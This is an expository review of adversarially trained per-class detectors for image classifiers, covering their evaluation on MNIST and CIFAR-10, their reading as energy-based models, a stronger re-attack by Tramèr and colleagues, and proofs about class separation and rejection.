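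Results in the original evaluation suggest that the attack on generative detection was not the best available. Yin and colleagues also tried two standard classification losses, cross-entropy and the gap between logits, applied to the ten detector scores. On CIFAR-10 these beat the detector attack only when the threshold was low enough to accept more than 90% of clean images. Most operators would want to run the system in that range, though the group presents the result as a limited exception. When the threshold is low, an attacker can easily push a wrong class's detector above it, and the main problem is to outscore the true class's detector. The two standard losses work on that directly, whereas the detector attack doesn't try to lower the true class's score.

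### Comparison with an adversarially trained classifier

A detector system is worth using only if it improves on a single robust classifier. Yin and colleagues compared theirs with the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues. They reported the detector system's accuracy, which is the share of clean images it accepts and labels correctly, and its error, which is the share of attacked images it accepts and labels wrongly. The robust classifier can't reject anything, so its error is the share of attacked images it labels wrongly.

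| Adversarially trained classifier | Clean accuracy | Error at the training limit | Error at a larger limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained at 0.3 | 98.4% | 8.0% | 94.1% (at 0.4) |
| CIFAR-10, trained at 8/255 | 87.4% | 53.1% | 70.9% (at 12/255) |

The detectors had their clearest advantage on MNIST when perturbations exceeded the training limit of 0.3. At 0.4, the robust classifier failed almost completely, while the generative classifier, trained with the same limit, remained robust. On CIFAR-10 at 12/255, the robust classifier did not collapse, and the two systems made similar numbers of errors on attacked images.

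At 8/255, the robust classifier labelled about 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, while generative detection scored 55%. But the detectors' score counts rejected attacks as successes, and the robust classifier was not given the option to reject. It could have been, for instance by withholding its label whenever its highest probability was low. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the eight-point lead comes from the detectors and how much from being allowed to reject.

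### How far an attacker has to move an image

The group's headline comparison with earlier detectors drops the fixed limit and asks how large a change an attacker needs to evade detection. The attack minimises

$$-\max_{i\ne y} z_i(x') + c\,\|x'-x\|_2^2,$$

where a larger c favours smaller changes. The attack succeeds if the highest-scoring detector belongs to a wrong class and its score is above the threshold, set to accept 95% of clean images. After a success, the search tries a larger c, and it goes through 20 rounds of this for each image. The baseline is the detector that Carlini and Wagner had found hardest to evade, which switches off random parts of the classifier (a technique called dropout).

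| Detector | Mean L2 distortion, MNIST | Mean L2 distortion, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout detector | 3.68 | 1.1 |
| Generative detection, trained at L∞ 0.3 | 4.40 | – |
| Generative detection, trained at L∞ 0.5 | 5.65 | – |
| Generative detection, trained at L∞ 8/255 | – | 1.5 |

A distortion of 5.65 on MNIST is equivalent to changing every pixel by about a fifth of the full range. Carlini and Wagner found that people start to notice something wrong with a digit at around 3.8, so evading these detectors requires a visible change. On CIFAR-10, a distortion of 1.5 is equivalent to changing every value by 7 levels out of 255, which a person would hardly see.

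The gains over the baseline, 54% on MNIST and 36% on CIFAR-10, are rough. Carlini and Wagner aimed each attack at a chosen wrong label, whereas Yin and colleagues accepted any wrong label, which is easier and should give smaller distortions, so in that respect the comparison is unfair to the new detectors. The MNIST baseline is also slightly too low, because another detector in Carlini and Wagner's survey reached 3.81 on that dataset. That detector, which estimated how densely training images surround an input in the classifier's last hidden layer, failed on CIFAR-10.

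The distortion figures are imprecise, and an appendix by Yin and colleagues gives the details. The comparison is meant to cover attacks that always succeed, but only 94.6% succeeded against the MNIST detectors trained at 0.5. The remaining images would presumably have needed larger changes, so the 5.65 may be too low. It may also be too high, because the search was coarse, and a search that misses the smallest successful change overstates the distance. On MNIST it used a step size of 1.0 for pixels that run from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10 it took 100 steps of L2 length 2.56 on the 0–255 scale, which can move an image by at most 1.004 on the 0–1 scale. The reported mean is 1.5, so the search must have started from altered copies of some images or used settings other than those listed.

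## What the detectors learn about each class

On MNIST, an attack strong enough to evade the detectors often makes the digit look like the one the attacker is aiming for. Yin and colleagues conclude that each detector has learned the distribution of its class's images, as well as how to separate them from the other training images. If so, an attacker could raise a cat detector's score only by making the picture more like a cat.

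### How attacks shape the scores

Ordinary training of a cat detector only has to rank cats above the other training images. It doesn't constrain the scores of inputs unlike either, so some of those may score very high. PGD searches for such inputs by starting from each out-of-class image and changing it to raise its score. Each round of training then lowers the scores of these attacked images and raises those of clean cat images. As a result, high-scoring regions with no cats nearby shrink whenever an attack finds them, while scores near clean cats stay high.

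*Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training* (Yin, Li and Rohde, 2022), the published version of their 2020 paper, demonstrates this in two dimensions, with the class data clustered at the centre of a square. When the out-of-class points started all over the square, training removed the stray peaks. When they all started in one corner, some stray peaks survived because no attack reached them. A perturbation limit restricts the search in a similar way. At 8/255, attacks stay close to the training images, so training doesn't correct the scores elsewhere.

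### Comparison with generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other, a generator that turns random noise into images and a discriminator that learns to tell those images from real ones. In asymmetric adversarial training, the detector is the discriminator and PGD replaces the generator, turning out-of-class images into inputs that the detector accepts. Unlike a generator, PGD has no parameters to train, and it starts again from real images every round.

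Both methods use the same quantity. Write D(x) for the detector's output, p_k for the distribution of clean class-k images and q for the distribution of generated or attacked images:

$$U(D,q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_k}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log(1-D(x))].$$

In 2019, Yin and colleagues argued that the convergence theorem for GANs also applies to these detectors. Without a perturbation limit, the attacked images would end up distributed exactly like class k, and the detector could do no better than output 1/2 everywhere. The limit prevents this because a dog photograph altered by at most 8/255 still shows a dog, which the detector can recognise.

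Yin, Li and Rohde later pointed out that a GAN solves min over q of max over D, while the detector's problem is max over D of min over q. In a GAN, the discriminator responds to a given generator, and the solution does not determine the discriminator's output where neither real nor generated images occur. In the detector's problem, the attacker responds to a given detector by moving every image to wherever the detector's output is highest.

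Their proof for an attacker with no limit is short. Let α be the detector's highest output anywhere. The attacker moves every image to a point with output α, so the second term of U is log(1 − α). The first term is at most log α. Therefore

$$\min_q U(D,q)\le\log\alpha+\log(1-\alpha)\le-\log 4,$$

and the last two are equal only when α = 1/2. To reach this maximum, the detector has to output 1/2 on all class data and at most 1/2 elsewhere. The result also allows a detector that outputs 1/2 everywhere and has learned nothing. In the two-dimensional experiment, training did leave lower outputs away from the class, but the plotted contours run only from 0.4972 to 0.4984.

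At best, then, unlimited attacks teach the detector only the support of the class, or where its data can occur. The density, which also captures how common each kind of input is, disappears. For fixed p_k and q, the score that maximises U is

$$z_k(x)=\log p_k(x)-\log q(x).$$

Once the attacked images have the same distribution as the class, the two terms in the score cancel, and a common kind of cat photograph scores the same as a rare one. If the perturbations are limited, the distributions may still differ, and the score can retain some information about density. But the score equals the log density, up to a constant, only if the attacked images are spread evenly, which the training doesn't ensure.

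### Scores as energies

An energy-based model assigns each input a single number, its energy. Training gives low energies to desired inputs and high energies to others, as *Energy-based Generative Adversarial Network* (2016) explains. Yin and colleagues take the negative of a detector's raw score as its energy. The constant in the density p(x | k) = exp(z_k(x))/Z_k, on which generative detection relies, is then

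$$Z_k=\int\exp(z_k(x))\,dx.$$

Computing Z_k requires summing exp(z_k) over all possible images. There are 256^3072 possible CIFAR-10 images, a number with about 7,400 digits, and no formula simplifies the sum for a neural network's score. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) notes that the need to compute Z also makes it impossible to train such a model directly, because lowering the energy of the data only helps if Z does not grow in proportion.

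Generative detection avoids computing Z_k by assuming it is the same for every class and that all classes are equally common. Yin later dropped the assumption about Z_k and added a learned constant to each of the ten scores. On CIFAR-10, this raised test accuracy only from 88.12% to 88.15%, and the constants, which started at zero, all stayed within 0.07 of it. So the raw scores were already comparable enough for classification, though this doesn't establish that the Z_k are equal. Eight of the ten constants ended between 0.058 and 0.068 away from zero. A few steps of equal size would produce that pattern, so the constants may be small partly because their training stopped early.

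### Density experiments

In one dimension, a computer can easily approximate Z_k, so we can compare the learned density with the true one. Yin and colleagues drew 500 class points from two narrow bell curves, half around 0.4 and half around 0.6, and trained a detector against 500 other points with a perturbation limit of 0.3. The second curve was half as wide as the first, so its peak should be twice as high, a difference that a detector would miss if it had learned only the support.

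The group reports that ordinary training found only a decision boundary, while adversarial training recovered the density. They report similar results for several two-dimensional shapes with 1,000 points per class. They judged the match from plots and gave no measure of error. In 2022, Yin, Li and Rohde wrote that the method's main limitation is its failure to learn density properly. The later analysis assumes unlimited attacks, so it doesn't strictly contradict the earlier plots, but those plots only weakly support reading CIFAR-10 scores as log densities.

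### Images made by raising a score

A second kind of evidence comes from using PGD with a large perturbation limit to raise one detector's score, then inspecting the resulting image. Yin and colleagues did this on MNIST with their own detectors and with the adversarially trained classifier of Mądry and colleagues. Both were trained at a limit of 0.3 and attacked at 0.4. Attacks on the detectors added recognisable strokes of the target digit. Attacks on the classifier also produced high scores for the target digit, but the changes to the image were not interpretable.

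The CIFAR-10 experiment started from random noise and allowed an L2 change of 30. The images produced with the detectors were recognisable as their class, whereas the classifier gave high scores to images that were hard to recognise, which researchers call "rubbish examples". A system that accepts any high-scoring input would accept these too, so having fewer of them is useful in itself.

Adversarially trained classifiers can also produce class features, but less clearly. Yin compared the two using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images as measured by a standard network, with lower scores being better. When generation started from noise, the ten detectors reached an FID of 50.4 and the robust classifier 61.8. When it started from real images of other classes, they reached 37.9 and 43.7, respectively.

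In *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021) explain the classifier's ability to generate images in terms of energy. Attacks find high-energy points close to real images, and training lowers the energy of those points, which leaves a flat, low-energy region around the data. Asymmetric training instead raises the energy of attacked images from other classes. In *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead treat adversarial training as an approximate way to fit an energy-based model, using attacked images in place of samples from the model.

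Recognisable images show that the score's gradient leads towards the class over long distances, at least along the paths that PGD took. Robustness depends on how the detector responds to every input within a short distance. An L2 change of 30 is about 17 times as long as a change of 8/255 to every value. The cat detector is defeated if it accepts even one dog image changed within the smaller limit, and PGD can generate a thousand good cat images without finding it.

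The group used the ImageNet dog detector trained at a limit of 0.3 to generate pictures of dogs and to retouch dogs' faces, even though the detector never became robust.

### From detector to image generator

Yin, Li and Rohde changed the training to improve the images. They trained one detector for a whole dataset, without class labels, and started the attacks from a large collection of unrelated pictures. They also removed the perturbation limit and gradually increased the number of PGD steps K, from 0 to 25 on CIFAR-10 and up to 40 on larger images. With x_K for the result of K steps from an unrelated image x₀, the objective is

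$$\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{x_0}[\log(1-D(x_K))]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}\|\nabla_x z(x)\|^2 .$$

The last term, called an R1 penalty, discourages scores that change sharply around real images. Without it, a detector trained on photographs of faces separated real from attacked images perfectly after a few hundred rounds. At that point the attacked images had barely changed and showed no facial features. The researchers think the detector had learned a few low-level features that were enough to tell the two apart. The airplane detector trained with overly large PGD steps probably failed in the same way.

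Standard training of an energy-based model raises the scores of real images and lowers those of samples from the model. Each sample comes from a long random walk through image space, and training is often unstable. PGD resembles that walk without the randomness. The detector's loss also scales each image's effect on the parameters, by 1 − D for real images and by D for attacked ones, so images that the detector already classifies correctly with high confidence have almost no effect. Keeping PGD but removing this scaling made the gap between real and attacked scores grow until it overflowed, even at a very low learning rate.

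On CIFAR-10, the new model had an FID of 13.2. The best energy-based model in the comparison had 9.6, and the best model of any kind had 2.2. On faces at 256×256 pixels, the new model scored 17.3, which was better than an earlier energy-based model (20.4) but worse than a GAN (8.0).

The paper reports no robust accuracy because a single detector doesn't use class labels. It instead tests whether the model can tell CIFAR-10 images from unrelated ones that an attacker has altered to raise their scores. This test used a separate model, trained with L2 limits of 0.25 on real images and 0.5 on unrelated ones, so the robustness results don't apply to the model that generated the images. The AUC was 0.93 for unaltered images of house numbers and 0.82 for attacked ones. For CIFAR-100, a set of similar pictures from other classes, it fell from 0.88 to 0.70. RATIO, a method that trains a classifier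 to stay unsure about unrelated images even under attack, performed about as well on attacked images, with an AUC of 0.81 for house numbers and 0.73 for CIFAR-100.

Yin, Li and Rohde also checked their attack on 256×256 images by raising its L2 limit. At a limit of 7, the AUC stayed above 0.87 for every pair of datasets, and at 100 it fell below 0.14, as it should if the attack works. The attack could still have missed changes that would have succeeded within the limit of 7.

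### One network that classifies and generates

The second successor puts everything into one classifier with K logits. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, first described the method, and Yin et al. published it in 2026 as *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*. The energy of an image combines all its logits s_y:

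$$E(x)=-\log\sum_y \exp(s_y(x)).$$

With σ for the logistic function, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}-\log p(y\mid x+\delta)\Big]}_{\text{robust classification}}\;\underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}[\log\sigma(-E(x))]-\mathbb{E}_{x_T}[\log(1-\sigma(-E(x_T)))]}_{\text{real against generated}} .$$

The first part is ordinary adversarial training with a perturbation limit. The second part picks a random class and runs up to T steps of PGD from an unrelated image to raise that class's logit, producing x_T, with no limit on the total change. Training starts from a classifier that is already robust, and on ImageNet the combined stage takes about one pass over the data or less. Adversarial training also keeps the gradients small, so the R1 penalty is unnecessary.

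At the ideal solution, E(x) is zero on all real data, so the exponentials of the logits sum to 1 and each logit equals log p(y | x). The logits then give the class probabilities but not how common an image is. Yin et al. therefore accept that, in theory, their model also learns only the support, though they suspect that stopping PGD after a fixed number of steps preserves some variation in density.

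Robust accuracy in the next table is the share of images classified correctly under AutoAttack, with L2 limits of 0.5 on CIFAR and 3.0 on ImageNet. The network can't reject inputs, so these figures can't be compared with those for the original detectors at 8/255.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training only | 92.4% | 75.7% | 28.4 |
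| CIFAR-10, combined, T = 40 | 91.9% | 75.8% | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10, combined, T = 50 | 90.7% | 74.7% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training only | 72.2% | 47.8% | 23.6 |
| CIFAR-100, combined, T = 45 | 65.8% | 45.9% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, 50-layer network, adversarial training only | 64.9% | 40.0% | 15.1 |
| ImageNet, 50-layer network, combined, T = 15 | 61.3% | 40.0% | 6.9 |
| ImageNet, 50-layer network, combined, T = 30 | 56.0% | 37.1% | 5.3 |

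The images became far better while robust accuracy stayed the same or fell. A larger network reached an FID of 3.3 on ImageNet, level with a strong specialised image generator. Its robust accuracy at the L2 limit was 56%, up from 33% for the starting network, but the starting network had trained against L∞ attacks and the new one against L2 attacks. With L∞ attacks throughout, robust accuracy at 4/255 fell slightly, from 59.4% to 57.9%, while FID improved from 44.5 to 4.1.

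Other models in the same comparison generate good images but have little robustness. One had an FID of 9.4 on CIFAR-10, about the same as the combined model at T = 40, but its robust accuracy was 32%. Another had an FID of 6.1 on ImageNet and a robust accuracy of 14%.

Better images did not make the network better at detecting unrelated inputs either. On attacked house numbers, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the combined model had an AUC of 0.833 using its highest class probability as the score, compared with 0.831 for adversarial training alone and 0.913 for RATIO. Using the learned energy as the score, its AUC was only 0.605. On attacked random noise, however, the energy had an AUC of 0.998, compared with 0.826 for the class probability.

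## Retesting the detectors with a stronger attack

Yin and colleagues released the ten CIFAR-10 detectors from their evaluation. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues attacked them at the same L∞ limit of 8/255, as part of a re-evaluation of thirteen defences. They chose defences from three leading machine-learning conferences to cover different ideas, and reported the results for all thirteen.

### Why the defence looked sound

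Tramèr and colleagues expected this defence to resist their attacks. They write that its authors "seemed to have done everything right".

Many failed defences did well in tests because of gradient masking, in which part of the defence makes gradients useless to an attacker but does not remove the adversarial examples. The per-class system gave no reason to suspect this. It consists of ordinary networks, with no random steps or unusual layers, and Yin and colleagues had tested each detector alone before attacking the whole system with a method designed for it. Changing an input to raise a detector's score, without a tight limit on the change, also produced recognisable pictures of the detector's class, as happens with adversarially trained classifiers. Useless gradients would be unlikely to produce such pictures.

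### What was wrong with the original test

In the original test of integrated detection, once the classifier had misclassified the input, PGD maximized the highest score among the nine wrong-class detectors. But the system uses only the detector for the class that the classifier predicts, so raising the horse detector's score doesn't help the attack if the classifier predicts "cat".

The test of generative detection used the same objective from the start. In that test, a wrong class is chosen only if its detector gives a higher score than the true class's detector, but the objective did not include the true class's score.

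The invented scores below illustrate the effect for altered versions of a dog photograph. The threshold is −2, and the objective is the higher of the cat and horse scores.

| Rule | Classifier's label | Cat score | Dog score | Horse score | Original objective | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | cat | −3.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | rejected |
| Integrated | cat | −1.5 | 0.0 | −6.0 | −1.5 | accepted as "cat" |
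| Generative | not used | −6.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | accepted as "dog" |
| Generative | not used | −6.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | accepted as "horse" |

Under both rules, the failed attack has a higher objective value than the successful one. PGD follows only that value, so it can move away from an image that would have fooled the system.

Tramèr and colleagues call an objective consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent objective, an attack can fail even if the optimiser finds its maximum. For example, raising all ten detector scores by the same amount increases the original objective for generative detection but leaves the predicted class unchanged.

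The usual checks for weak attacks do not detect this problem. When Yin and colleagues gave PGD many more steps, the airplane detector's AUC barely changed. So PGD was raising that detector's score about as far as it could, but the result does not show whether someone attacking the full system should try to raise it.

Loosening the perturbation limit would not have helped much either. When Yin and colleagues removed the limit to measure how much an attacker has to change an image, an attack built on the same objective evaded generative detection on 99.95% of CIFAR-10 images. An attacker who can change an image freely can raise scores that don't matter and still succeed, but at a limit of 8/255, raising them uses up part of the small change allowed.

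The original results contained one sign of a problem: standard classification losses beat the group's own objective at low rejection thresholds. A standard automated test could not have settled whether the problem was real. Tramèr and colleagues note that tools such as AutoAttack do not apply directly to many systems that can reject inputs, so someone has to design the attack by hand.

The AUCs of the individual detectors do not have this flaw, because the attack in those tests targeted the same score that determined the result.

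### The new results

The new objective counted only scores that affect the outcome. Tramèr and colleagues also aimed at each wrong class separately and kept the most successful attack on each image. With thresholds that reject 5% of clean images, robust accuracy fell as follows:

| Rule | Original attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated detection | 30% | 11% |
| Generative detection | 55% | 37% |

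Integrated detection lost nearly two thirds of its robust accuracy, and generative detection lost a third. The new attack also used more computation, with 100 PGD steps for each of the nine wrong classes, compared with 20 steps in all in the original CIFAR-10 test. Tramèr and colleagues did not measure how much of the drop came from the better objective and how much from the extra search. The airplane detector's results suggest that more steps alone would have made little difference, but trying every wrong class probably contributed to the drop.

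The 26-point gap between the two rules probably arises mostly because fooling an unprotected classifier is easier than outscoring the true class's detector.

An accuracy of 11% is compatible with an average single-detector AUC of 0.894, because the attacker needs to fool only one of the nine detectors. If the detectors failed independently and no images failed before the attack, each detector would have to accept an altered version of only about 22% of images to reduce the system's accuracy to 11% (0.78⁹ ≈ 0.11).

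Even the better figure, 37%, is lower than the figure of over 40% that Tramèr and colleagues report elsewhere in the same paper for an 18-layer classifier with ordinary adversarial training, on the same dataset and limit. The detectors scored lower even though they used ten networks and their score counts rejected attacks as successful defenses.

The retest covered only CIFAR-10 at one perturbation limit. On MNIST, generative detection's lead over a robust classifier was measured with the original attack objective and could shrink under a better one. The distances that an attacker needed to move an image were measured with the same objective, so they may be too high.

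### How close the new figures are to the truth

The new figures of 11% and 37% are only upper bounds, but Tramèr and colleagues think a better attack is unlikely to lower them much. Their reasons are that the defence is simple and produces recognisable images, that their own attack is also simple, and that a harder search, with 200 steps and ten random restarts, lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point.

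The first two reasons had also led Tramèr and colleagues to expect that the defence would hold. They are good evidence that its gradients are usable, but little evidence of how many images an attacker can get through. The extra steps and restarts show that PGD could hardly improve further on the new objective, much as earlier checks had shown for single detectors under the old one. The simplicity of the new attack is therefore the most persuasive of the four reasons, because the attack has few parts that could go wrong and no longer rewards raising irrelevant scores. Even so, Tramèr and colleagues leave it as an exercise for readers to reduce the accuracy further, "especially for the generative classifier".

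### Why the detectors did not collapse

The new attacks reduced the accuracy of most of the thirteen defences to that of a comparable model without the defence. Yu and colleagues' two-test detector, which had no adversarial training, fell to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and under 1% on ImageNet, and it detected none of the attacks.

Adversarial training is the most likely reason the per-class detectors kept some robustness. An attacker can imitate the signals that Yu's detector relies on while keeping the wrong label, but the per-class detectors have no such separate signal. Each was trained on images that PGD had altered to raise that detector's score, and for some images the new attack found no change within 8/255 that fooled the detector.

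However, adversarial training does not ensure that a more complicated system beats a simple one. Another of the thirteen defences, ME-Net, drops random pixels from an image, reconstructs the image from those that remain and classifies the result. Its adversarially trained version had a robust accuracy of 50% under the original attack but 32% under a stronger one. The same type of network reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues think the attack used in ME-Net's training was too weak to approximate the worst case. They suspect a related problem in the per-class detectors.

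### The proposed repair

One-sided training doesn't teach the dog detector to keep its score high on altered dog photographs, and when that score falls, another class can more easily outscore it. Tramèr and colleagues suggest training every detector on each attacked input, including the detector for the true class.

This repair would mainly help generative detection. Under the integrated rule, once the attacker has fooled the classifier, the system does not use the true class's detector, so raising that detector's score does not affect the result.

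It would also lose some of the advantages of one-sided training. At the MNIST limit of 0.5, where any digit can become the same grey square, the detector for 3 would have to accept that square when it came from a 3 and reject it when it came from an 8, which is impossible. At smaller limits the two requirements may not conflict, but the detector's task is still harder than before.

The 2022 experiment in which Yin attacked both in-class and out-of-class images tested a version of this repair. With d_k for the detector's output, training maximises

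$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in X_k}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon_1}\log d_k(x+\delta)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\in X_{\setminus k}}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon_2}\log\big(1-d_k(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

In the first term, the attacker alters images of the detector's own class, X_k, to lower the score. In the second, the attacker alters all other images to raise it. Setting ε₁ to zero restores the original one-sided training.

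This raised the AUC of the airplane detector, the only one tested, under L2 attacks and lowered it on clean images. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because the AUC measures how well one detector ranks different images, while generative detection depends on comparing different detectors' outputs for the same image. Yin did not report the robust accuracy of ten detectors trained on both sides, so the effect on a complete system is unknown. Yin also trained the detector separately, against attacks on that detector alone. Tramèr and colleagues' suggestion could equally mean attacking the whole system and training all ten detectors on the resulting image. That would be close to ordinary adversarial training of a single classifier with ten outputs, and the detectors could no longer be trained independently.

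Two later papers use the same idea but don't test it on per-class detectors. Vashagh and Razavi-Far train a single verifier to recover the true label of attacked images. In 2026, Yin's group published a combined classifier and image generator that applies ordinary adversarial training to all its class outputs.

### Yin's smaller detectors

In Yin's 2022 paper, the full set of ten smaller detectors did slightly better than a robust classifier under L2 attacks on CIFAR-10. The detectors were apparently trained one-sidedly, and neither system could reject inputs. On this evidence, one-sided training can match ordinary adversarial training after all.

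The attack behind that result may be too weak. Yin says that it follows Tramèr and colleagues, and it tries each wrong class separately, but the formula in the paper only raises the wrong class's score and ignores the true class's. When a system cannot reject inputs, the attack's success depends on how those two scores compare, so this objective is inconsistent in the same way as the original one. The robust classifier faced an attack on the standard classification loss, which takes the true class into account. If the experiment followed the printed formula, a consistent attack could easily erase a lead of two percentage points.

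### The original group's response

Tramèr and colleagues contacted the group behind each of the thirteen defences before publishing. Twelve groups confirmed the results, and one, which the paper does not name, did not reply.

Yin and colleagues last revised their paper in October 2022. A footnote to the abstract now directs readers to Tramèr and colleagues for "a thorough evaluation". The abstract no longer includes the "performance guarantee" from the 2020 conference version, but the body keeps the original CIFAR-10 results. A later copy of the conference record has the revised abstract but not the footnote, so someone who reads only that page would not learn of the retest.

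Yin was more direct in the paper on smaller detectors, published two months after the revision. Citing the retest, Yin described the original generative classifier as ten times larger than an ordinary robust classifier and "much worse" in performance.

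## When separation is possible and how hard it is to learn

The CIFAR-10 detectors' low robust accuracy has two possible causes. Some attacked images of dogs may be identical to clean images of cats, so no detector could tell them apart, or a perfect detector may exist that training failed to find. The distances between images of different classes help determine whether a perfect detector exists. Whether training can find one depends on data and computing time, and in theory, learning a detector is closely related to learning a robust classifier.

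### How far apart the classes have to be

A perfect cat detector accepts every clean cat and rejects every image of anything else, even after an attacker has changed that image by up to ε. These two requirements conflict only if some non-cat image is within ε of a clean cat, so that the attacker can turn it into an exact copy of that cat. Otherwise, a detector that accepts all clean cats and nothing else is perfect.

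A more tolerant detector also works. Let D be the smallest distance between a cat and a non-cat, and suppose D is greater than ε. An attacked non-cat is still at least D − ε away from every clean cat, so the detector can accept any image closer than D − ε to a clean cat.

A robust classifier needs a wider gap between classes, of more than 2ε. It has to label every image within ε of a cat as "cat" and every image within ε of a dog as "dog". If a cat and a dog are 2ε apart or less, the image halfway between them is within ε of both and would need both labels.

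Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove that this much distance is also enough. Write X⁽ⁱ⁾ for the set of all possible images of class i. Their classifier picks the class with the nearest member:

$$g(x)=\arg\min_i\; \mathrm{dist}\big(x, X^{(i)}\big).$$

A clean image of a cat is at distance 0 from the cat class and more than 2ε from every other class. A change of size ε moves each of these distances by at most ε. The changed image is therefore within ε of the cat class and more than ε from every other class, so its label remains "cat".

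### Measured distances

Yang and colleagues measured L∞ distances between images with different labels in four datasets, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For each dataset, they found the smallest distance between two training images and the smallest distance between a test image and a training image.

| Dataset | Closest training pair | Closest test–training pair | ε in their comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
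| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The SVHN training figure leaves out three of 73,257 images: two copies of one picture with different labels, and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet has a few similar cases. No classifier can be right about both copies of a picture when their labels differ, but such cases are too rare to matter for accuracy.

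Any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some colour value, which is 54 levels on the 0–255 scale. Attacks are usually limited to changing each value by 8 levels. At that limit, the classes must be more than 8 levels apart for a detector to work and more than 16 for a robust classifier. Both conditions hold easily, so overlap between the classes in this dataset doesn't explain why the per-class detectors did badly.

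Attackers on MNIST get much larger limits. At a limit of 0.3, a robust classifier requires images of different digits to be more than 0.6 apart, and the closest pair is 0.737 apart. At 0.5, they would have to be more than 1.0 apart, which is impossible because pixels run from 0 to 1. An attacker can then turn any image into the same uniform grey square. A classifier has to give that square a single label, so its robust accuracy can't exceed the share of the most common digit, about 11%.

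At a perturbation limit of 0.5, a detector only needs the two classes to be more than 0.5 apart. An 8 moved 0.5 by an attacker is still at least 0.237 from every clean 3 in the training set, so the detector for 3 can reject it while accepting those 3s. The high AUCs that Yin and colleagues measured at this limit are therefore possible in principle.

The MNIST classifier adversarially trained at a limit of 0.3 mislabelled 94% of digits attacked at 0.4. Overlap between classes probably explains few of these errors. A classifier can be perfect at 0.4 only if digits with different labels are more than 0.8 apart. Some training pairs are closer than that, but no test digit is within 0.8 of a training digit with another label.

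Even the weaker condition can fail. Tramèr points to a 2021 detector whose designers claimed success against L2 changes of up to 8.9 on MNIST, much more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed changes that large can often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which no detector can recognise as an attack.

### Limits of the distance argument

These are distances between the images in a dataset, and adding images can shrink the smallest distance but never increase it. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements don't prove anything about all possible images, but argue that close pairs must be rare because none turned up in the test sets. That argument is fairly strong for CIFAR-10, where none of the 10,000 test images is within 2ε of a training image from another class. This implies, with 95% confidence, that less than about 0.03% of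 similar new images would be that close. The bound covers only closeness to those 50,000 training images, though, and the full set of possible cat and dog images is far larger.

A bigger problem is that the perfect classifier measures the distance to every possible cat image, while a real one has only the cat images in its training set. L∞ distance depends only on the colour value that differs most, so a new photograph of a cat can easily be closer to some stored dog than to any stored cat. A classifier that used stored images would then mislabel the photograph even without an attack, and a detector built the same way would reject it. Separation guarantees that a good rule exists, but a learner still has to find it by working out what cats have in common.

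An attack can also change an image enough that its original label no longer fits. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked people to label CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack had altered by up to 8 levels out of 255 to fool a very robust network. From this small study, they estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. In one example, people disagreed about whether an altered picture of a horse showed a horse. So a change of 8 levels can make a picture ambiguous, even though the nearest real photograph of another class in the dataset is 54 levels away.

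Such images are a bigger problem for a classifier than for a detector. The classifier counts as correct only if it labels the image "horse", whereas a system with a detector can reject the ambiguous image and still count as correct. That system fails only if it accepts the altered horse as a normal image of another class.

### A robust detector gives a robust classifier

Tramèr proved that the option to reject is worth at most a factor of two in the perturbation limit, if computing time doesn't matter.

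Let g be a complete system of classifier and detector, which returns a label or the rejection ⊥. From g, Tramèr builds a classifier h that always returns a label. Given an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, h works as follows:

1. Run g on x̂. If g returns a label, return that label.
2. If g rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that g accepts, and return g's label for it.
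3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

If g is robust at ε on an image, then h is robust at ε/2 on that image. To prove this, suppose g is robust at ε on a clean image x with true label y. By definition, g(x) = y, and g returns either y or ⊥ on everything within ε of x. Now suppose an attacker moves x to some x̂ at most ε/2 away.

If g accepts x̂, it must return y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If g rejects x̂, the search in step 2 always has something to find, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and g accepts it. The search may come across a different accepted input x′ first, but that does no harm:

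$$\|x'-x\|\;\le\;\|x'-\hat x\|+\|\hat x-x\|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon,$$

so g(x′) = y as well. In every case h returns y, which completes the proof.

A system with 60% robust accuracy at 8/255, counting rejected attacks as correct, therefore yields a classifier that never rejects and has at least 60% robust accuracy at 4/255. The classifier h is also at least as accurate as the original system g on clean images, because it gives the same label as g whenever g gives one.

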